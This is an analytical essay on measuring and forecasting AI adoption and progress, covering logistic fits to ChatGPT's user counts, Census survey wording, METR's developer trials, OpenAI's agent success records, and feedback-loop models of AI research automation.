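ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users when OpenAI held its first developer conference in November 2023, according to Coconote's transcript of the 2025 keynote. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million in October 2025, and the company announced 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026 in *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026).

Three points determine a logistic curve. For any proposed ceiling K, the odds at each date are N/(K − N), where N is adoption at that date. The right ceiling makes the odds grow at the same rate in both intervals.

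| Proposed ceiling | Yearly growth of the odds, 2023–2025 | Yearly growth of the odds, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.7-fold | 7.8-fold |
| 1.42 billion | 4.4-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 1.6 billion | 4.1-fold | 3.1-fold |

The fitted ceiling is about 1.42 billion, which would mean that ChatGPT has reached 85% of it and passed the midpoint in August 2025. If the last figure had been 1.3 billion, or 8% higher, the fitted ceiling would have been about 1.65 billion, or 16% higher. Companies round such figures to the nearest hundred million.

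The curve passes exactly through its three points, so testing it requires other data. Dataconomy's *ChatGPT reaches 800m weekly active users* (2025) gives two earlier figures, and an Agence France-Presse report on CTV News gives two from 2026.

| Date | Reported weekly users, millions | Fitted curve, millions |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 | 533 |
| August 2025 | nearly 700 | 710 |
| Late February 2026 | 900 | 991 |
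| End of July 2026 | just over 1,000 | 1,151 |

The fit is good for 2025 but poor for 2026. Absolute growth on a logistic curve can only fall after the midpoint, but ChatGPT took almost ten months to go from 800 million to 1 billion users and then gained another 200 million in two months.

Refitting the curve with each new figure would have given very different ceilings. With February's 900 million as the last point, the ceiling is 1.02 billion and ChatGPT is at 88% of it. With July's figure, the ceiling is 1.09 billion and ChatGPT is at 92%. Two months later, ChatGPT had passed both ceilings, and the new fit put it at a smaller share of the estimated ceiling than either earlier fit had.

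OpenAI also overestimated how fast ChatGPT would grow. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reports that the company had aimed to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, seven months before it did. Agence France-Presse attributed the delay to competition.

The burst that followed is harder to explain. In a November interview, OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry, said that growth was speeding up, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said that 250 million people used ChatGPT's voice features every week and that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). New uses like these may have attracted people, but students returning from their summer holidays could also have contributed. In early December the company still gave the total as "over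 1.2 billion", according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The fitted curve predicts 1.24 billion for that date, so we can't tell from the rounded figure whether the burst continued.

Even a good estimate of ChatGPT's ceiling would be too narrow for AI as a whole, because it leaves out people who prefer another chatbot. A ceiling of 1.42 billion is about a sixth of the world's population. When someone switches from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, ChatGPT loses a user but the number of AI users stays the same. Adding up the users of every product would overstate the total, because many people use more than one.

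The ceiling also depends on how often someone has to use a product to count as a user. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported in June that the app had passed a billion monthly users. Weekly users didn't reach a billion until the end of July. A forecaster who mixed the two series would mistake the difference between them for growth.

### Breadth and depth

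The breadth of AI use can be close to its ceiling while its depth, the amount of use per user, is still low. Suppose 90 of a firm's 100 employees use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Breadth is at 90%, so the number of users can grow by only a ninth. But employees use AI for only 135 of the firm's 4,000 weekly working hours, so total use could grow tenfold without any new users.

Real firms can look much like this. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves. But the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

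Depth of adoption can stay low for a long time because trying AI is much easier than reorganising work around it. An employee can ask a chatbot a question on the day they first hear of it, but handing over a whole task may first require complements such as access to company records. A shortage of chips can also limit heavy use before it limits the number of users.

OpenAI's figures show the same gap. In September 2026, more than 35 million people a week used ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's products for delegating work to agents, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. In December, over 100 million users, or about 8%, were paying. In February, the company had reported 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, together about 7% of weekly users at the time.

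The number of tokens OpenAI processes for outside developers has grown faster than the number of ChatGPT users. Between November 2023 and October 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users rose eightfold, while developers' tokens rose 20-fold, from 300 million to 6 billion per minute. When ChatGPT had just over 900 million users in 2026, OpenAI was processing 15 billion tokens per minute for developers, according to the company. Users had grown by about an eighth since October 2025, and tokens had grown 2.5-fold. Dividing these tokens by ChatGPT's users wouldn't give tokens per user, because the developers' tokens serve other companies' products.

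No single unit measures depth of use well. Token counts overstate it when a new model writes more text to do the same job, and spending understates it when prices fall. Hours of human use miss the work that agents do unattended. Agents also leave depth with no obvious ceiling, because one person can start any number of them, while time spent with a chatbot can't exceed 168 hours a week. The next section covers whether deeper use raises output.

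### What surveys count as using AI

Surveys avoid the problem of tracking a single product, but their results range from under 10% to almost 70%.

| Survey | What it counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, autumn 2025 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| US Census Bureau, from November 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function | 17% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Share of employees who work at such firms | 32% |
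| US worker surveys | Workers who use AI on the job | 35–40% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% |

The Census Bureau surveys US businesses every two weeks and first asked about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they had used it in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The question covered only use in "producing goods or services", so it excluded firms that used AI only for marketing or accounting. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the reported share rose from about 10% to 17%.

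*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and two co-authors, examines why 35% to 40% of US workers said they used AI at work when only 5% to 7% of firms did. In Europe, where surveys ask firms about both production and any use, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. Applying the European pattern to the 7% of US firms that used AI for production in early 2025 gives 34% for any purpose.

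They conclude that the gap between workers and firms was mostly an artifact of the survey wording. Their test supports this only in part, because the broader question produced 17%, half of what they had predicted. They suggest that the European survey produces higher figures because it lists eight technologies, which may remind people of things they wouldn't otherwise think of as AI.

How researchers weight the answers matters about as much as the wording. The Bureau's main figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a company with 30,000, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that they employed 32% of workers. That is slightly below the share of workers who report using AI in worker surveys. If firms knew about and counted all their employees' AI use, the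 share of workers who use AI couldn't be higher than the share who work at firms that use it. Some employees therefore probably use AI without the person who fills in the firm's survey knowing about it or counting it, although the two kinds of survey also cover somewhat different groups of workers.

AI companies' usage records don't depend on people's memories, but they cover only those companies' users. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of task. This helps measure depth of use among Claude's users, but it can't show how many people use no AI at all.

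### Extrapolating the Census series

Ramp, which sells expense-management software, welcomed the new question in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The piece also quotes a Census economist who opposed the question because the Bureau would lose the ability to track growth since 2023. Adoption levels from before and after the change can't be compared, and joining them would make adoption appear to accelerate sharply in November 2025.

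The growth rates within each period are still useful. On the old question, the odds of a firm using AI grew by about two thirds per year from September 2023 to October 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the newer results, shows the share on the new question rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, so the odds again grew by about two thirds per year. By this measure adoption kept the same pace, though the calculation assumes that every firm will eventually use AI.

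The assumed ceiling largely determines the forecast. With a ceiling of 100% and the same growth in the odds, firms would reach the midpoint around the end of 2028. With a ceiling of 50%, they reached it in the autumn of 2026. Logistic curves with these two ceilings, drawn through the first and last survey results, differ by at most 0.2 percentage points over the period, while results often move by half a point or more from one survey to the next. The surveys therefore can't yet show which ceiling is right.

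Short-term changes can also mislead. In September 2025, a widely shared chart showed AI use among firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% to 12%. Willison's update a year later, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), showed that on the broader survey question, the same group's share had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The dip was therefore not the start of a plateau.

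The Bureau changed its wording again in October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" and gives new examples. The first two results after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%, close to the 24.6% before it. Any effect seems small, but ruling out a shift of half a point would take more surveys.

Asking both versions for a few months, each to a random half of the firms, would have measured the effect of either change directly.

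Firms' own plans have predicted AI use six months ahead quite well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Around the end of 2025, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI six months later, and the July surveys found 21.5% and 21.8%. However, two accurate forecasts during a period of steady growth are limited evidence of reliability, and six-month plans give no information about the level at which adoption will stop rising.

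### Giving each wave of AI its own curve

A single S-curve with a fixed ceiling will underestimate growth if new kinds of AI keep creating new uses. One remedy is to give each kind its own curve. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) divides adoption into three phases, in which people first try a chatbot, then get AI help inside software they already use, and finally delegate whole tasks to agents.

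Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, turns a similar idea into numbers. The index scores how far a firm has reorganised itself around AI on a scale from 0 to 10, and its path over time is the sum of three logistic curves:

| Wave | Ceiling | Growth rate per month | Midpoint, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine learning and automation | 4.0 | 0.38 | 18 |
| Generative AI and agents | 3.5 | 0.42 | 36 |
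| Autonomous AI | 2.5 | 0.32 | 60 |

A firm that followed this path would gain 0.38 points per month in month 18 but only 0.08 in month 27, when its score would be just under 4. By month 36, its monthly gain would be back up to 0.37. Anyone who fitted a single logistic curve in month 27 would probably put the ceiling near 4 instead of 10.

This flexibility requires many parameters. Each of the three waves needs a ceiling, a growth rate and a midpoint, which makes nine parameters, eight of them free because the ceilings must add up to 10. Barr also lets advances in AI raise each ceiling and bring each midpoint forward, which adds two exponents per wave and brings the total to 14 free parameters.

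Barr chose the values rather than estimating them from firms' histories, and calls the application to 14 companies illustrative. He converts each company's score into a place on the curve, so the scores can't test the curve's shape. In a separate check on ten companies, those with higher scores in 2021 tended to have larger gains in profit margins over the next two years (rank correlation 0.82). This is some evidence that the scores measure something useful, but it doesn't help determine the number of waves.

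The figures above for ChatGPT cover seven dates. A single logistic curve has three parameters, two waves have six, and three waves have nine, which is more than the number of data points. Two waves, with the second beginning in the summer, would probably fit the slow growth of early 2026 and the burst after July almost perfectly, but six parameters can fit seven points closely even if the burst was seasonal. The estimate of the second wave's ceiling would also depend on only one or two rounded numbers.

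An older model, published by John Norton and Frank Bass in 1987, needs fewer parameters. It extends the Bass model to successive generations of a product, with customers moving from each generation to the next. All generations share the same p and q, and each adds one parameter that combines the size of its market with how much its customers buy. Three generations then need five parameters, because the launch dates are known. Sharing p and q assumes that every generation spreads in the same way, which is doubtful for AI if people can start using a chatbot in a minute while agents need access to a firm's systems.

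Researchers have rarely tested such models on AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found only a handful of quantitative studies, including one of AI patents, one of 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and one of a single American university.

Separate user counts for each wave would help forecasters more than an elaborate equation would. A forecaster who knows only ChatGPT's total has to guess which users belong to a new wave. In September 2026, OpenAI published the number of people who delegate work to agents. If it did so regularly, forecasters could fit a separate three-parameter curve to that number. At 35 million users, it would still be too early to estimate the ceiling, but they could measure the growth rate within a year.

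## Separating model progress from deployment progress

Counts of users and hours don't show what people achieve with AI, or why they achieve more than they did a year earlier. The model or tools may have improved, or users may have become more skilled. Staff may also have changed which tasks they give to AI, which is easy to miss. The success rate rises when they stop handing over tasks that used to fail.

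### Four study designs

Researchers can separate these causes in four main ways, each of which holds something different fixed.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an unchanged model | The model | Deployment progress |
| Swap the model | Tools, tasks and the kind of user | Model progress |
| Randomise access | The date and, on average, the users and tasks | The effect of having AI at all |
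| Stagger the rollout | Anything that affects all teams alike | The effects of access and experience |

Suppose the law firm from the first section keeps its model for a year and repeats its test with planted errors every month. If the contracts stay equally hard, any improvement is deployment progress. This method doesn't work if the developer updates or withdraws the model during the year. The lawyers keenest on AI may also switch to a newer model on their own, leaving the firm to study the least interested ones. If the firm counts errors in its everyday contracts instead of planted ones, a change in its clients can look like progress.

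People remember the solution to a task they have already done, so researchers comparing models often give each model to a different group, chosen at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that gives a model extra training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

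This is unusually clean evidence of model progress, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured result. A swap can also understate a new model's benefit, because a short trial may end before people change working habits that suited the old model.

Such trials need not cost much. The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes that engineers use each new model to complete about 50 fixed tasks, averaging an hour each, for roughly $10,000 per model. Testers would compare these times with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. The estimates could be badly wrong, but the error cancels when two models are compared on the same tasks. If the interpreter would take 40 hours without AI, both speed-ups halve and their ratio stays the same. However, the engineers would use the latest coding agent, so isolating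 the model's effect would also require keeping the harness unchanged.

A trial that randomises access to AI compares people or tasks with AI to others without it at the same date. It measures the combined effect of the model, the tools and the users' skill. Repeating the trial a year later would show how much that effect had improved, but not how much each of the three had contributed.

In a staggered rollout, a company gives AI to its teams one after another, ideally in random order. The next table gives invented figures for a company that replaced its model in June. Output is scaled so that a team without AI in March scores 100.

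| Team | Has had AI since | Output in March | Output in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 110 | 135 |
| B | July | 100 | 125 |
| C | Not yet | 100 | 104 |

In September, teams A and B use the same model, but A has six more months of practice, which adds 10 points to its output. B has as much practice in September as A had in March, but B's output is 15 points higher than A's was then. Team C gained 4 points over the same six months without any AI, so factors other than AI account for 4 of the 15 points and the new model accounts for 11.

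This calculation is unreliable if managers give AI to the most eager teams first, or if waiting teams borrow it from colleagues. If the company also upgraded its harness in June, the 11 points include the effect of that upgrade. Once team C gets AI, there is no team without it left for comparison.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. With the AI tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

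The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) recounts that the developers themselves thought AI had made them faster. Surveys that ask people how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, but METR doubts that the effect is that large.

One trial also can't show how AI affects other developers on other projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if results varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeated trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more. That range depends heavily on the assumed variation, but it is a reason not to treat 19% as a general fact about AI in 2025. The models also changed during the trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals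 study* that the later models needed far less guidance.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give these results:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
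| Ten of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the time returning developers needed with AI, relative to working without it, fell by almost a third between the two trials. Better models may be the reason, but the developers had also had months of practice, and agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become much more common. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits "more recent AI models", but comparing the two trials can't establish that.

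METR considers the results of the second trial unreliable, mainly because people who like AI increasingly refuse to work without it. Some developers declined to take part for this reason, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours but would take a person twenty.

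For example, suppose a developer's tasks all take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts half of them to two hours each but doesn't help with the rest. AI then saves 40% of the time overall. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 27%. Becker and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

Other problems are harder to correct for. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so it is unclear how much time they spent on the agent's task.

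METR could assign each developer to work with or without AI, instead of assigning task by task. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more AI enthusiasts would stay away, and the results would be less precise. Swapping models avoids the refusals because every participant gets AI. It can measure progress from one model to the next, though not the total benefit of AI.

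### OpenAI's records of delegated research

Companies' own records cover far more real work than any trial, but without random assignment they don't separate the causes of progress. OpenAI has published some of the most detailed records. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases where the outcome is uncertain, and groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

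EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports results from an updated method that OpenAI published in November. The results count only tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models are only one possible explanation, because other things changed over the same months. Valued at customer prices, the median researcher's daily agent use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI attributes such increases partly to more activity, more expensive models and changes to harnesses. Researchers also had more practice instructing agents.

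The tasks changed too. In January, agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, researchers also used them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. OpenAI warns that its success rates don't isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they assign.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. If agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a share w of the tasks is easy, the overall success rate is:

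S = 0.8 · w + 0.2 · (1 − w)

The success rate S is 26% if 10% of tasks are easy and 44% if 40% are easy. It rises by 18 points even though the agents are no better at either kind of task. OpenAI's increase for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 points.

Agents' success rates at OpenAI vary about as much between kinds of task as in this example. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, raising the share of monitoring from zero to 39% would lift overall success from 25% to 46%. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew most, but this doesn't show that such a shift caused the published increase.

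The changing mix could also make progress look smaller than it was. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. If the tasks within each time band became harder, the agents improved by more than the table shows. We can't tell from the averages which effect was larger.

OpenAI could check by calculating October's success rate for each kind of task and then weighting those rates by each kind's share of tasks in March. In the invented example, this would give 26% for both months and correctly show no progress. This works only if the categories are narrow, because the monitoring tasks could also have become easier. A better test would be to give the March and October models the same sample of March's tasks, with the code as it was then, in the same harness.

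It is also unclear what "faster" means when people change which tasks they do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes AI's effect on people's old tasks, on their new tasks and on the value of their work. Consider a researcher who spends 20 hours a week in discussions, where AI doesn't help, and 20 hours writing scripts, which AI makes ten times as fast. The old week's work now takes 22 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the researcher still spends 20 hours on scripts, the new 40-hour week produces work that would have taken 220 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5.5 times. The gain in value probably lies between the two, because the extra scripts are worth less than the ones the researcher wrote before.

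The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the company's agents. But METR's 2025 trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models.

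The gap is even wider for the best model available on 1 September. Its projected horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Other evidence suggests that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. One likely reason is that benchmark tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration, as METR pointed out in January.

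But the size of Naam's gap depends on the choice of 80%. The next table fits METR's horizon formula to OpenAI's two time bands, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Horizon inside OpenAI | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October horizon at 80% is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures. It had barely grown since March, which fits Naam's claim that progress at work is much slower than on benchmarks. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which isn't far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they come from extending the fitted curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

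The two horizons grew at different rates because the curve became flatter. In March, the odds of success were half as high in the longer band as in the shorter one, and in October they were only 37% lower. One would expect a flat curve if some tasks fail whatever their length.

Critics have replied to Naam that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. People completed nearly all of METR's benchmark tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist. Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens an 80% horizon. The next table assumes a model whose 80% horizon on possible tasks is 6.6 hours, or 33 times 12 minutes, and whose odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

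| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 hours |
| 10% | 3.3 hours |
| 15% | 1.7 hours |
| 19% | 20 minutes |
| 20% or more | None |

Impossible tasks could thus account for almost all of the 33-fold gap, but OpenAI's other figures suggest that they don't. With 19% of tasks impossible, this model would complete 73% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents completed 46%. To bring the rate down to 46%, about 49% of the tasks would have to be impossible. That share is high, but perhaps not absurd given that a task counts as a failure if the agent needs any human help. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

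The ECI may also be the wrong basis for the comparison, because it gives a projected horizon rather than a measured one. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, explaining a 33-fold gap would require an error of 25 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. An error that large seems unlikely, but the rate comes from models with horizons of a few hours at most and may not hold for newer ones.

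Critics also suggest that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Matching the models already accounts for part of this lead, which is one reason the gap with OpenAI is 33-fold rather than 133-fold. Anthropic's models could still do better at real work than their index scores imply, but Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the next section covers.

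The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This share can't be converted into a horizon, because "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings.

The gap could also arise because OpenAI and METR base task lengths on different people's working times. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff on tasks from METR's software. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would need, a 12-minute task there might count as one to three and a half hours in METR's suite. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

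Naam is right that we can't infer a horizon for real work directly from a benchmark. The evidence for much slower progress at work is weaker, because it depends on the 80% threshold and on tasks that changed over time.

### Faster tasks and faster processes

Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up the work they belong to. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between automating tasks and speeding up a whole process. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the process speeds up by:

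1/((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 60% and s = 10, the whole process is 2.2 times as fast. Making AI another ten times as fast raises this only to 2.5, because people still have to do the other 40%. Someone who looked only at finished projects might conclude that AI had stopped improving. If AI could instead do 90% of the work at the original tenfold speed, the process would be 5.3 times as fast.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottlenecks in its research. In August, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents produced. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

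The gap between benchmarks and real work also matters for the idea of a "capability overhang", that AI can already do far more than people use it for. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) expresses a version of this view, contrasting what the latest systems can do with the public's lingering view of AI as chatbots and better search. If the overhang is large, deployment could keep progressing for years even if models stopped improving.

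Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that overstate what models can do, while someone who believes in an overhang could blame poor tools and inexperienced users. Giving the same model to more skilled people with better tools would help distinguish these explanations. If the model already has the ability, the gap should narrow. OpenAI's researchers are close to this test case because they are among the most experienced users and have very large budgets, yet their agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In interviews, some of them also criticised the agents' research judgment, which suggests a limit in the models themselves.

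An overhang is more plausible in ordinary firms, where even executives use AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. But low use doesn't prove there is one, since some of them may have tried AI and found it didn't help with their work.

Firms can also take years to benefit from a model they already have. When a powerful new technology arrives, they spend time training staff and redesigning their work. Productivity statistics include this time but not the value of the resulting skills and processes, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. The next table shows an invented firm with 100 employees that uses the same AI model throughout.

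| Year | Employees serving customers | Employees reorganising the work | Output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.20 |

In year 1, AI appears to have made the firm less productive. Measured from that low point, productivity then grows by 33% in two years, although the lasting gain is only 20%. All of this growth is deployment progress, but if the firm had installed a new model at the start of year 3, its managers would probably have credited the model with that year's gain.

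The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that doesn't work, because a useless tool would lower productivity in year 1 too. Records of how employees spend their time would help distinguish a useless tool from a temporary fall in output. If the ten employees in the table are redesigning the work, they explain the whole fall, whereas a useless tool would also lower the output of the 90 who still serve customers.

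## Joint forecasting models and their record

Anyone who fits a fixed S-curve to AI capability assumes that AI models won't change the curve. That assumption fails if AI companies use their models for AI research, because better models then speed up the work that produces the next ones. Joint forecasting models put this feedback into equations and calculate compute, research and capability together.

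### The AI Futures Model

One of the most detailed joint models comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) follows a leading AI company through a loop, which in simplified form has five steps:

1. The company's staff and chips grow along a path that the forecaster supplies. Some chips train models, some run experiments and some run AI coders.
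2. People and AI coders use the experiment chips to test ideas. The number of experiments, multiplied by "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), gives the research effort.
3. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, but each improvement takes more effort than the last.
4. Efficiency times training compute gives effective compute, which determines how capable the company's AI is.
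5. More capable AI writes more of the code and has better research taste, so research effort rises and the loop starts again.

The forecaster also has to say how much effective compute each stage of automation requires. One stage is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model set the requirement using METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

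The choice changes the forecast by years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years of work to one. These changes, along with some new data, moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) put the best 80% horizon in March 2026 at 70 minutes. The table uses a plain exponential to give a rough idea of what each change does. It shows the months needed to get from 70 minutes to the required horizon, assuming 2,000 working hours per year.

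| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 68 | 49 |
| One year | 59 | 43 |

The required horizon could be much shorter still. Cotra suggests that most software projects lasting many months may break down into tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, and the wait would be about 24 months. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

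In August the AI Futures Project added a method that estimates how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolates that instead of time horizons. The method extrapolates the speed-up's excess over 1, so a speed-up of 1.2 would grow to 1.4, then 1.8, then 2.6, until it reached the level the forecaster expects of an Automated Coder.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps the feedback loop but has fewer parts and deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at their early 2026 rates. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

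According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines*, in the model the automated share of research is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute. If effective compute grows exponentially, the share follows a logistic S-curve over time, with a ceiling of 100%.

Research output can keep growing while this curve flattens. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, then by the formula from the last section, research is 2 times as fast at 50% automation, 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. The rise from 90% to 99% looks like a plateau on a chart of automation, but it multiplies research speed by ten, provided the company has enough chips to run the experiments.

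### What makes growth speed up or flatten

The equation for algorithmic progress from the section on compute shows which parameters matter. The growth rate of efficiency was c · R^λ / A^φ, where R is research effort, A is efficiency and φ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does some of the research, R rises with A. Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by ε percent, with staff and chips fixed. Then:

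g_A = constant · A^(λε − φ)

Growth speeds up if λε is greater than φ and slows if it is smaller. The ratio λε/φ therefore measures the strength of the feedback loop, with a threshold at 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if φ = 1 and the first takes five months.

| Doubling | Loop strength 0.6 | Loop strength 1 | Loop strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.0 months | 5 months | 5.0 months |
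| 2nd | 6.6 months | 5 months | 4.4 months |
| 4th | 11.5 months | 5 months | 3.3 months |
| 10th | 61 months | 5 months | 1.4 months |

If the supply of chips and researchers keeps growing, a loop below the threshold multiplies the long-run growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − loop strength), which is 2.5 for a strength of 0.6. Progress slows down if that supply stops growing.

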